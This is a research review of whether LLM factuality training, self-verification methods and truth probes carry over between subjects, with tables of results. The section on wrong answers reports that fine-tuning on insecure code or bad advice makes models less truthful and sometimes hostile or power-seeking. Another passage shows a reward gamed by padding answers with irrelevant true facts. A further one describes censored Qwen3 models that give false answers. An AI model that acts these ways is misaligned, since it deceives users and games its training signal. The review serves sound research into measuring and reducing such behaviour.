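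Tian and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 296 people and tested it on 59 others. Compared with a version of Llama 2 7B that had only ordinary fine-tuning on the same task, it made more correct claims per biography (17.1 instead of 12.2) and fewer incorrect ones (2.0 instead of 5.2). On medical conditions absent from training, correct claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and incorrect ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. The drop in errors therefore did not come only from making fewer claims. The tests covered new people and new conditions, but no model trained on biographies was tested on medicine.

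Preference tuning supplies no new facts, because the model wrote both answers in each pair. At best, it teaches the model to prefer claims it has good grounds for. Fine-tuning on more accurate text from elsewhere can make a model less factual. In *FLAME* (2024), this happened with biographies written using retrieval, even though those biographies were more accurate than the model's own. This fits the earlier evidence that learning new facts can increase hallucination. "Training on true statements" is therefore too loose a description of what might transfer, because it doesn't distinguish facts the model already knew from new ones.

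### From biographies to other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tuned two models on biographies alone and tested them on three other data sets: requests for open-ended explanations, questions with a false premise, and short questions about particular people and things. The table gives the results for DPO. The first two columns show the percentage of claims that were correct, and the last two show accuracy.

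| | Biographies (trained) | Open-ended topics | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, after | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |

Llama 2's gain on open-ended topics was 38% as large as its gain on biographies, and Llama 3's was 57% as large. Both models made slightly more correct claims and slightly fewer incorrect ones, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. The gains on open-ended topics are small, at 2 and 3 points, and the test had only 100 prompts.

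The other two columns are hard to reconcile with a general truthful disposition. Yuan and colleagues tried five preference-tuning algorithms on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and accuracy on short questions fell in all ten cases. On false premises, all five algorithms improved Llama 2, but four made Llama 3 worse.

Yuan and colleagues think the models learned too little from the biographies to change much elsewhere. When they compared Llama 2's word choices before and after tuning, they found almost three times as many changes in biographies as in open-ended answers. Learning too little could explain a small gain, but not a loss of 27 points on false premises. Accuracy on short questions also dropped further as they added more biography pairs, which looks more like specialisation in one kind of answer than too little learning.

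Training on short answers reversed some of the damage. Yuan and colleagues added training in which the models judged whether single claims from the biographies were true, using claims that the model had judged inconsistently. This raised Llama 3's accuracy on short questions from 70.2% to 77.3%, above its original level. Adding trivia questions about the same people worked about as well (77.9%). The form of the training answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as their subject.

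### Fewer errors, but also fewer facts

A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, so ordinary DPO rewards some errors in the preferred answer and penalises some facts in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested it on biographies, which were not part of the training. The share of correct claims rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. On new questions of the trained kind, the same scoring method gave a rise from 19.4% to 25.6%, so by this measure the gain was larger outside the training domain than inside it. (A second scorer, which had also labelled the training data, put the gain inside the domain at 28 points.)

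Much of the improvement on biographies came with a loss of detail. Incorrect claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model became somewhat selective, since errors made up 65% of the original claims but 78% of the net reduction in claims. It may have learned to leave out claims it was unsure of, and it may also have learned to write shorter biographies, which would tend to keep famous facts and lose obscure ones. Comparing the two versions of the model at the same number of claims would help separate these explanations.

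Training on topics similar to the test topics helped slightly more than training on less similar ones. Gu and colleagues used the model's activations to divide the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them. Training on the near group raised the score from 49.2% to 73.4%, while training on the far group raised it to 68.9%, about four fifths of the gain. Training on a wider range of topics also helped. With the same number of questions, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, and three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. This fits the prediction that varied training favours general habits, but all the questions came from the same collection and had similar forms.

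### Reinforcement learning on long answers

Later work rewards detail as well as accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing a long answer, and scored each answer with

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

where *T* is the number of claims, *F* is the number that a web search supports, and *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and overall quality.

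Chen and colleagues needed *B* because a model can raise the other two terms, accuracy and detail, with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded only those two terms, 74.5% of the trained model's claims were supported, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

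Their main model, trained with *B* but without the separate detail term, did much better. They wrote the training prompts partly in the style of one benchmark, LongFact. Across the five other benchmarks, the average share of supported claims rose from 42% to 66%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 22 to 27. This is the strongest published gain from training towards accuracy. However, the training prompts covered many subjects, so the result is better evidence of transfer to new sets of questions than of transfer between subjects.

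Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address the loss of detail differently, by rewarding answers for covering a checklist of facts. They compile the checklist before training from facts that the original model can state and that Wikipedia supports. They report that rewarding only the share of correct claims consistently made models cover fewer facts.

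A reproduction by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives reason for caution about all these gains. They rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' method, and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B. Almost none of the results on four common tests were significantly better than the untrained model's. One exception was an artefact of one-sentence answers, and the other was a rise of 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a combined measure of accuracy and detail. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original studies, and ran Chen and colleagues' method for only a tenth of the published training. Chen and colleagues' full method may therefore work as reported, but nobody has yet confirmed that independently.

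The version of Chen and colleagues' method in this reproduction also behaved inconsistently on short questions. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the untrained model got about 34 right and 154 wrong and declined the rest. The trained model got 52 right and 534 wrong, and its hallucination rate rose from 16% to 56%. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, it declined 37% of questions, up from 11%, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 23%. A model that had become more truthful in general should not start guessing on one test and refusing on another. Amatya and colleagues found that the supervised first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, caused almost all the changes in accuracy on these tests.

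Differences of 2 or 3 points between subjects, like those that Yuan and colleagues found, are small compared with the effect of changing how answers are scored. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the scores of the methods that wrote long answers by 4 to 15 points, and checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered scores by about 20 points.

### What spreads from wrong answers

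OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject can make it misbehave far outside that subject. It compared the model's internal features before and after training, and the feature with the most influence on this misbehaviour was associated with toxic characters. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) studied smaller models and derived a direction for hallucination by comparing a model's activations when it is inventing things with those when it is not. Fine-tuning on flawed answers, including wrong mathematics, shifted models along directions like this one, and models that shifted further showed more of the corresponding behaviour.

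The trait that spreads from one subject to others could be falsehood itself, carelessness, or a malicious character. If it is a malicious character, models should become untruthful and hostile together. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides a way to check this. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws, with two runs per model, and used versions trained on secure code as a control. They tested the models on TruthfulQA and on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as power, violence and deception. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote after secure training that it would end a friendship with someone who betrayed it, but after insecure training it described confronting the person with a gun.

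Of the 15 runs with a significant effect, eight measurably reduced only truthfulness, two measurably increased only hostility or power-seeking, and five did both. This is evidence against a malicious character being the only explanation. The effects may overlap more than these counts suggest, because a run that narrowly misses statistical significance on one test counts as unaffected on that test. GPT-4o showed both effects, worsening by 19.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA and by 13.4 on the unfinished sentences.

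Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 did worse on the unfinished sentences, but several of those sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. Seven of the 12 became less truthful on TruthfulQA. Ten of the 12 responded the same way to both kinds of training, with six becoming less truthful each time and four neither time. Susceptibility may therefore depend more on the model than on the subject, but with so few models, this pattern could be chance (p = 0.07).

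Truthfulness usually fell late in training. In 11 of the 13 runs where training on insecure code made a model less truthful, stopping earlier prevented the drop and kept an average of 99% of the coding behaviour. A model can therefore usually learn the narrow behaviour without becoming less truthful elsewhere. In the other two runs, truthfulness fell almost from the start.

These results don't distinguish a tendency to state falsehoods from carelessness. Insecure code and reckless advice are examples of both, and either trait would lower a TruthfulQA score. The pattern of errors would better distinguish the two. A careless model should make different mistakes when asked the same question repeatedly and should do no worse than chance on multiple-choice questions, whereas a model that recognises the right answer and avoids it could score well below chance.

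### Internal traces of training on wrong answers

If training on falsehoods creates a general tendency, it might leave a trace inside the model that is common to different subjects. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) looked for such a trace in five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned into an "honest" version on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. Probes trained to tell the two versions apart on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of nearly 1. On seven MMLU subjects, from philosophy to college physics, the AUROC changed by less than 0.007 for four of the models and fell by 0.087 for the smallest, Pythia 1.4B.

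The probe may be detecting something other than dishonesty, even though this looks like almost perfect transfer. The two versions have different weights whether or not the questions come from MMLU. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning left a trace whatever the training answers contained. This trace was detectable from the first layer, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Further analysis suggested that it was largely separate from the trace related to honesty.

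In a second, more damaging test, Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, and the AUROC fell almost to chance. A general signal of falsehood should survive rewording. Steering the models along the direction was inconclusive because changes large enough to affect their answers also made their writing less fluent. High AUROC on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that a tendency to give false answers had spread there. Comparing both versions' accuracy on MMLU with the original model's would be a more direct measure.

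### Teaching honesty to censored models

Training towards truth is easier to interpret when the model has already learned the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models whose developer trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these topics but sometimes give correct ones, which suggests they have learned more than their answers usually show.

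Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on honest replies about unrelated topics. In some examples the model answered truthfully despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted deceiving the user earlier. They then asked the models 90 questions on censored topics, ten times each, and another model rated the answers for accuracy and completeness. This fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to make the answers more truthful, although no method removed all the false answers.

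Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, which has no special emphasis on honesty, also raised the honesty scores, so this result is weaker evidence for a general honest disposition than it first appears. Some of the improvement may come from further training of any kind, which could weaken the censorship much as fine-tuning weakens a model's tendency to say "I don't know". Only the gain beyond that from ordinary data can count as an effect of honesty training. For instance, if honesty data raised the score by 20 points and ordinary data by 15, the honest content would account for 5 points.

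Putting examples in the prompt avoids this problem because it does not change the model's weights. Casademunt and colleagues prompted the model with 16 of its own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and this also made its answers on censored topics more truthful. The examples may have encouraged the model to continue as a truthful writer would, which Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis would predict. They may also have moved the conversation away from the format in which the model had learned to censor itself. Omitting the usual chat formatting was also among the methods that worked best.

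### Whether falsehood spreads more easily

Training on wrong answers in one subject appears to affect other subjects more than training on accurate ones does, but comparing raw scores favours that result. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 law questions correctly, gets 10 wrong although it has the facts, and lacks the facts for the other 20. Apart from lucky guesses, training towards truth in medicine can correct at most the 10, whereas training towards falsehood can spoil all 70. If each kind of training changed 30% of the answers it could affect, training towards truth would add 3 correct answers and training towards falsehood would remove 21, even though both had spread equally.

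The training also differs in strength. Wrong-answer experiments often use data in which every example is bad. In preference tuning, the preferred answer may be only slightly more accurate than the rejected one, with errors in both. Model size differs too. Most of the accuracy studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code consistently caused broad misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion.

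However, good behaviour can also spread quickly when a model has recently lost it. The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that had become broadly misaligned. False answers also do not always spread to other subjects. The Qwen3 models learned to say false things about certain political topics, but they still produced enough correct TruthfulQA answers for Casademunt and colleagues to use as examples. Those models also had a great deal of ordinary training, which may have kept the censorship from affecting other subjects.

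A fair test would train three copies of one model. The first would train on correct answers to a set of medical questions, limited to answers the model can already produce. The second would train on wrong answers to the same questions, matched in length and style, and the third on unrelated text in the same format. Researchers would then test all three on legal facts that the original model is known to have stored, including some that it usually fails to state. They could compare the share of correct answers lost after false training with the share of failed answers recovered after true training, subtracting the third copy's corresponding change from each.

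## Self-verification without domain data

Self-verification tests a model's answer against the model's own further outputs. It usually needs no data from a new subject, but it may not work equally well in every subject. Its success depends mainly on whether the model's errors vary between attempts and whether answers in the subject are easier to check than to produce.

### Comparing repeated answers

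A model that has learned a fact should state it nearly every time, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a test for individual sentences:

1. The model writes an answer, such as a short biography.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with random variation.
3. For each sentence in the first answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
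4. The sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it.

If 14 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.7, which suggests that the model made it up. Other versions replace the judge with a comparison of wording or a small model trained to spot contradictions.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score a whole question instead:

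1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. The program estimates the probability *p* of each meaning. The simplest estimate is the share of answers in the group.
4. It computes the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If six of ten answers date an event to 1912, three to 1913 and one to 1921, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical dates would give 0 even if the date were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method misses such consistent errors, and aim to catch only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts.

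The grouping step can also cause false alarms. In one reported example, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998", and the method counted these as different meanings.

Across six models and five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, search queries, biomedicine and school mathematics), semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. The classifier did worse still when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training questions. Since these figures are averages, semantic entropy could still have done poorly on one of the five sets.

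### From biographies to competition mathematics

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari et al., 2026) tested consistency checks on two very different subjects. It used biographies written by GPT-3 and GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The table shows how well three checks picked out correct text, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring would get about 27 on the biographies and 14 on the mathematics, where correct text was rarer. The percentages show how far each check got from random (0%) to perfect (100%).

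| Judge that compares the samples | Biographies | AIME mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Small contradiction model | 66.1 (54%) | 17.5 (4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 (55%) | 57.0 (50%) |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 (65%) | 24.3 (12%) |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle to validate mathematics. Their conclusion holds for two of these judges, but most of GPT-3.5's apparent drop disappears after adjusting for the rarity of correct solutions. (Its correlation between score and accuracy did fall sharply, from 0.78 to 0.30.) The choice of judge therefore mattered at least as much as the subject. Two long solutions can share nearly every step and still end with different answers, so it is often unclear whether one "supports" the other. The judges also had only a few other solutions to compare each one against.

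Training a checker on general material helped mostly with biographies. When Muhammed and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to recognise whether one sentence implies another, its score rose from 58.6 to 67.1 on biographies, but only from 17.1 to 17.4 on mathematics. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on logic questions, hoping the skill would carry over to checking mathematical solutions. It flagged 89% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 9% of the right ones, so it had learned little more than to reject nearly everything.

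### Asking the model whether it is right

A check that takes less computation is to show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability it gives to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* calls this P(True). It worked better when the prompt also contained several other sampled answers, although this helped less with code and mathematics than with short answers. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples from the same test already labeled true or false, so good calibration requires a few labels from each new domain.

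The same paper describes a score called P(IK), for "I know", which is the model's prediction, before it answers a question, of whether it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict how many would be right. The table gives the AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of question.

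| Tested on | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, code and story completion |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained score kept 51% of its in-domain gain over chance on Python functions, 34% on school mathematics and 29% on story completion. It did better on arithmetic than on trivia, perhaps because the size of the numbers makes it easy to see how hard a sum is. It was especially poorly calibrated on story completion, where it was too low for nearly every question.

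Neither training set included school mathematics, yet AUROC on it rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when training covered more kinds of question. This fits the prediction that varied training favours general strategies, though one of the added subjects was arithmetic, which is closely related. The models date from 2022, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

Newer models still assess themselves better in some areas than others. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, their ability and the effort each task had taken. The ratings predicted failure better on factual recall than on multi-step reasoning. Effort was usually the best predictor for reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often the best for recall. A team that asks only for confidence may therefore miss a useful signal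 in mathematics.

### Checking the parts of an answer separately

Chain-of-Verification, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, checks the individual facts in a longer answer:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that does not contain the draft.
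4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City. When the program asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

Answering each question separately matters because language models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt. Without checking, 55.9% of the facts in Llama 65B's biographies were correct. This rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each question separately. Adding an explicit comparison with the draft raised the figure to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which a model often answers with yes whether the fact is right or wrong.

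The method works when a model has stored a fact but failed to use it. On questions asking for lists of people, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Checking removed fairly few correct facts from biographies, which went from an average of roughly 9.3 correct and 7.3 incorrect facts to 8.8 correct and 3.5 incorrect.

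These tests drew mainly on Wikipedia and Wikidata, which cover facts that models have often seen. A system that could search the web still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of the same weakness in specialised fields such as engineering, where a model may confirm a wrong answer because it has no better information to check it against.

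### Revising an answer without outside help

The simplest form of self-correction is to ask a model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually lowered accuracy. After one round, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions.

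Earlier papers had reported gains, but some had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions this way. Using the key meant that the model didn't have to do the hardest part of revision itself, which is to leave right answers unchanged.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple formula for the trade-off:

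change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

where *A* is the accuracy before revision, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But it had started at 89% accuracy, so it had far more right answers to spoil, and it lost 1.1 points overall. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 60%, it would have gained about 11 points. Self-correction can therefore help in one domain and hurt in another even if the model revises equally well in both.

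Zhang tested 29 open models and got much more mixed results than those of 2023. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some of the gains probably reflect poor first attempts. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but 17.4% is unusually low for that model. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier study of a writing task, where revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

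Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have had mixed results from revising their answers. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points from revision, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. About half of Phi's first attempts had hit a length limit before the reasoning was finished, so its result doesn't show how well it would revise a complete answer. Reasoning models may also gain less from a separate review because they can correct themselves as they reason. Models not trained to reason at length can also do this to some extent. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that they could often recover.

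Zhang also trained a small classifier to decide when a model should revise. It raised Qwen2.5-7B to 86.0% on BoolQ, compared with 80.8% for never revising and 72.3% for always revising. But on causal reasoning it blocked every useful revision by one model, which stayed at 56.1% when always revising would have given 83.7%. The classifier also needs labelled answers, which removes the main attraction of self-verification. (Reinforcement learning can train a model to correct its own answers, so results from prompting alone are not an upper limit.)

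### Calculation and recall

Revision works best where a model can check an answer against the question itself. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows accuracy before and after revision, and the share of correct answers that revision made wrong.

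| | SAT | Right answers spoiled | HLE | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | under 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | under 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

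Accuracy rose on both tests, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models kept almost all their right answers and fixed many wrong ones. On HLE, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, so they seem to have been guessing again more than checking.

A check that is easy in principle doesn't help if the model cannot carry it out. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had models rate their own answers and measured how much accuracy rose from keeping only the better-rated ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose 17 percentage points from 8.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models did not improve. Code is easier to check because a program can run the tests, although the results then count as outside feedback.

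*Mind the Gap* found almost no benefit from self-verification on isolated facts. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, and selecting among its own answers added at most 0.3 points. A question about someone's birthday contains nothing that helps verify the date, so the model has to check its answer using the same memory that produced it.

Recognising a fact can still be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when they later trained on other material, they lost the ability to state it before the ability to confirm it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data such as share prices and basketball scores. Self-verification may therefore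 help with facts that a model has only partly learned.

However, the researchers supplied the wrong answers in those tests, and a model probably has more trouble rejecting its own errors. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models.

Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson and colleagues taught the models a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both answers as correct. A model checking a statement about a repealed law could make the same mistake, because new texts often don't say explicitly that the old version is wrong.

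The near-zero gain on Natural Questions is compatible with the good results for semantic entropy, which included questions from the same source. *Mind the Gap* tested whether a model could pick a better answer to the same question, while semantic entropy indicates which questions a model is likely to answer unreliably. If a model gives ten different birthdays for the same person, the disagreement is a reason to distrust its answer, but none of the ten is likely to be right. On recall questions, self-verification is therefore more useful for deciding when to abstain than for finding the correct answer.

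### Checking one model with another

A second model might catch errors that the first makes consistently. In *Mind the Gap*, more capable checkers improved results more, but more capable models made errors that were harder to catch. A checker that works well on a small model may therefore miss many errors in its successor.

How much a second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a program accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4. Even if they give the same wrong answer on all 4, only about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 12 questions and both are right on 72, then 12 of the 84 accepted answers are wrong. That is 14%, not much better than the 20% error rate of either model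 alone.

None of these studies measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. Models probably do so often when the question involves a popular misconception, since developers train them on much of the same web text, and less often when it involves an arbitrary fact that each model has to guess.

Copies of one model are a poor substitute for a different model. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems over two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

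### What the extra checks cost

Reviewing and revising an answer once takes three model calls instead of one. Chain-of-Verification takes about 23 with ten checking questions and a separate comparison for each. SelfCheckGPT takes far more for long answers because it judges each sentence against every extra sample. Its test used 20 extra samples per biography, and the biographies averaged eight sentences, so each required about 160 judgements.

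Computing semantic entropy requires ten answers, plus up to 90 comparisons between them if they all differ in meaning. Fewer samples may be enough, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a way to estimate the entropy with less compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting the entropy from the model's activations, which takes about a tenth of the compute but loses some accuracy.

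In mathematics, extra samples can also improve the answer itself. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, majority voting raised accuracy from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer on three test sets. For a fact the model never learned, extra samples mostly give a better estimate of how uncertain the model is.

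## Truth probes trained on one domain and tested on another

A probe takes much less computation than self-verification, because it reads activations that the model has already computed. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) found that a probe added about 2% to the time the model took to write its answer. But a team may have to label new answers in each subject to train the probe. Some researchers have found that a probe trained on one kind of question is nearly useless on another, while others have found that it keeps over 90% of its benefit.

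### Building a probe

Most researchers follow the same four steps:

1. Collect labelled text. Some feed the model ready-made statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Others let the model answer questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Choose a token. Most use the last one, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole answer.
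3. Choose a layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared the distance between true and false statements with the spread inside each group, and picked the layer where the ratio was highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 of 32, counting from 0.
4. Fit the weights on some of the examples and test them on the rest.

The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which finds the weights θ and the constant *b* that minimise

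(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where *h* is the list of activations for one example, *y* is 1 if the example is right and −1 if it is wrong, and *N* is the number of examples. If θ·*h* + *b* is 1.4, the example adds 0.22 to the sum when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong. The last term penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. This matters because a probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, so it could otherwise fit accidents of the training set.

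A simpler probe sets θ without fitting, as the mean activation of correct examples minus the mean activation of incorrect ones. It often does worse in its training domain, but it has less opportunity to pick up quirks of that domain.

Bao and colleagues checked that probes of this kind cannot create a truth signal by themselves. On statements about types of animal, four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B's real weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers. The signal therefore comes from the model's training, but it may reflect something other than truth, such as the length of an answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), which used one model's activations to judge text from other models, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. However, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when it ranked responses of similar length, so length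 explained little of its success.

### Using the score

The most direct use of a probe is to withhold answers with low scores. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. Out of every hundred original answers, it removed about 16 wrong ones and 4 right ones, but kept about 29 wrong ones.

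A system can also search for documents when the probe's score is low. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary search instead of a discarded correct answer, so a fairly weak probe may be good enough.

Third, a probe can be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. This is riskier, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, including false answers that the probe misclassifies as true. Training also changes the activations that the probe takes as input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to refit their probe after accuracy training, even though they had not used it as a reward.

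A probe used for filtering or searching must still rank answers well in the new subject, but its cut-off doesn't have to transfer, because a few labels from that subject can reset it. A probe used as a reward must also work on the new kinds of answer that the language model produces as it trains, which may differ from anything in the probe's own training data.

### Reading a train-test matrix

Researchers usually present transfer results as a grid, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports the grid below, which shows the average AUROC for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

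| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
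| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The diagonal gives the results within each domain. Each row shows how one probe performs on the other domains, and each column shows how well different probes work on one domain. A column of low scores can mean that errors in that domain are hard to detect. For example, even the probe trained on code reached only 0.585 on code.

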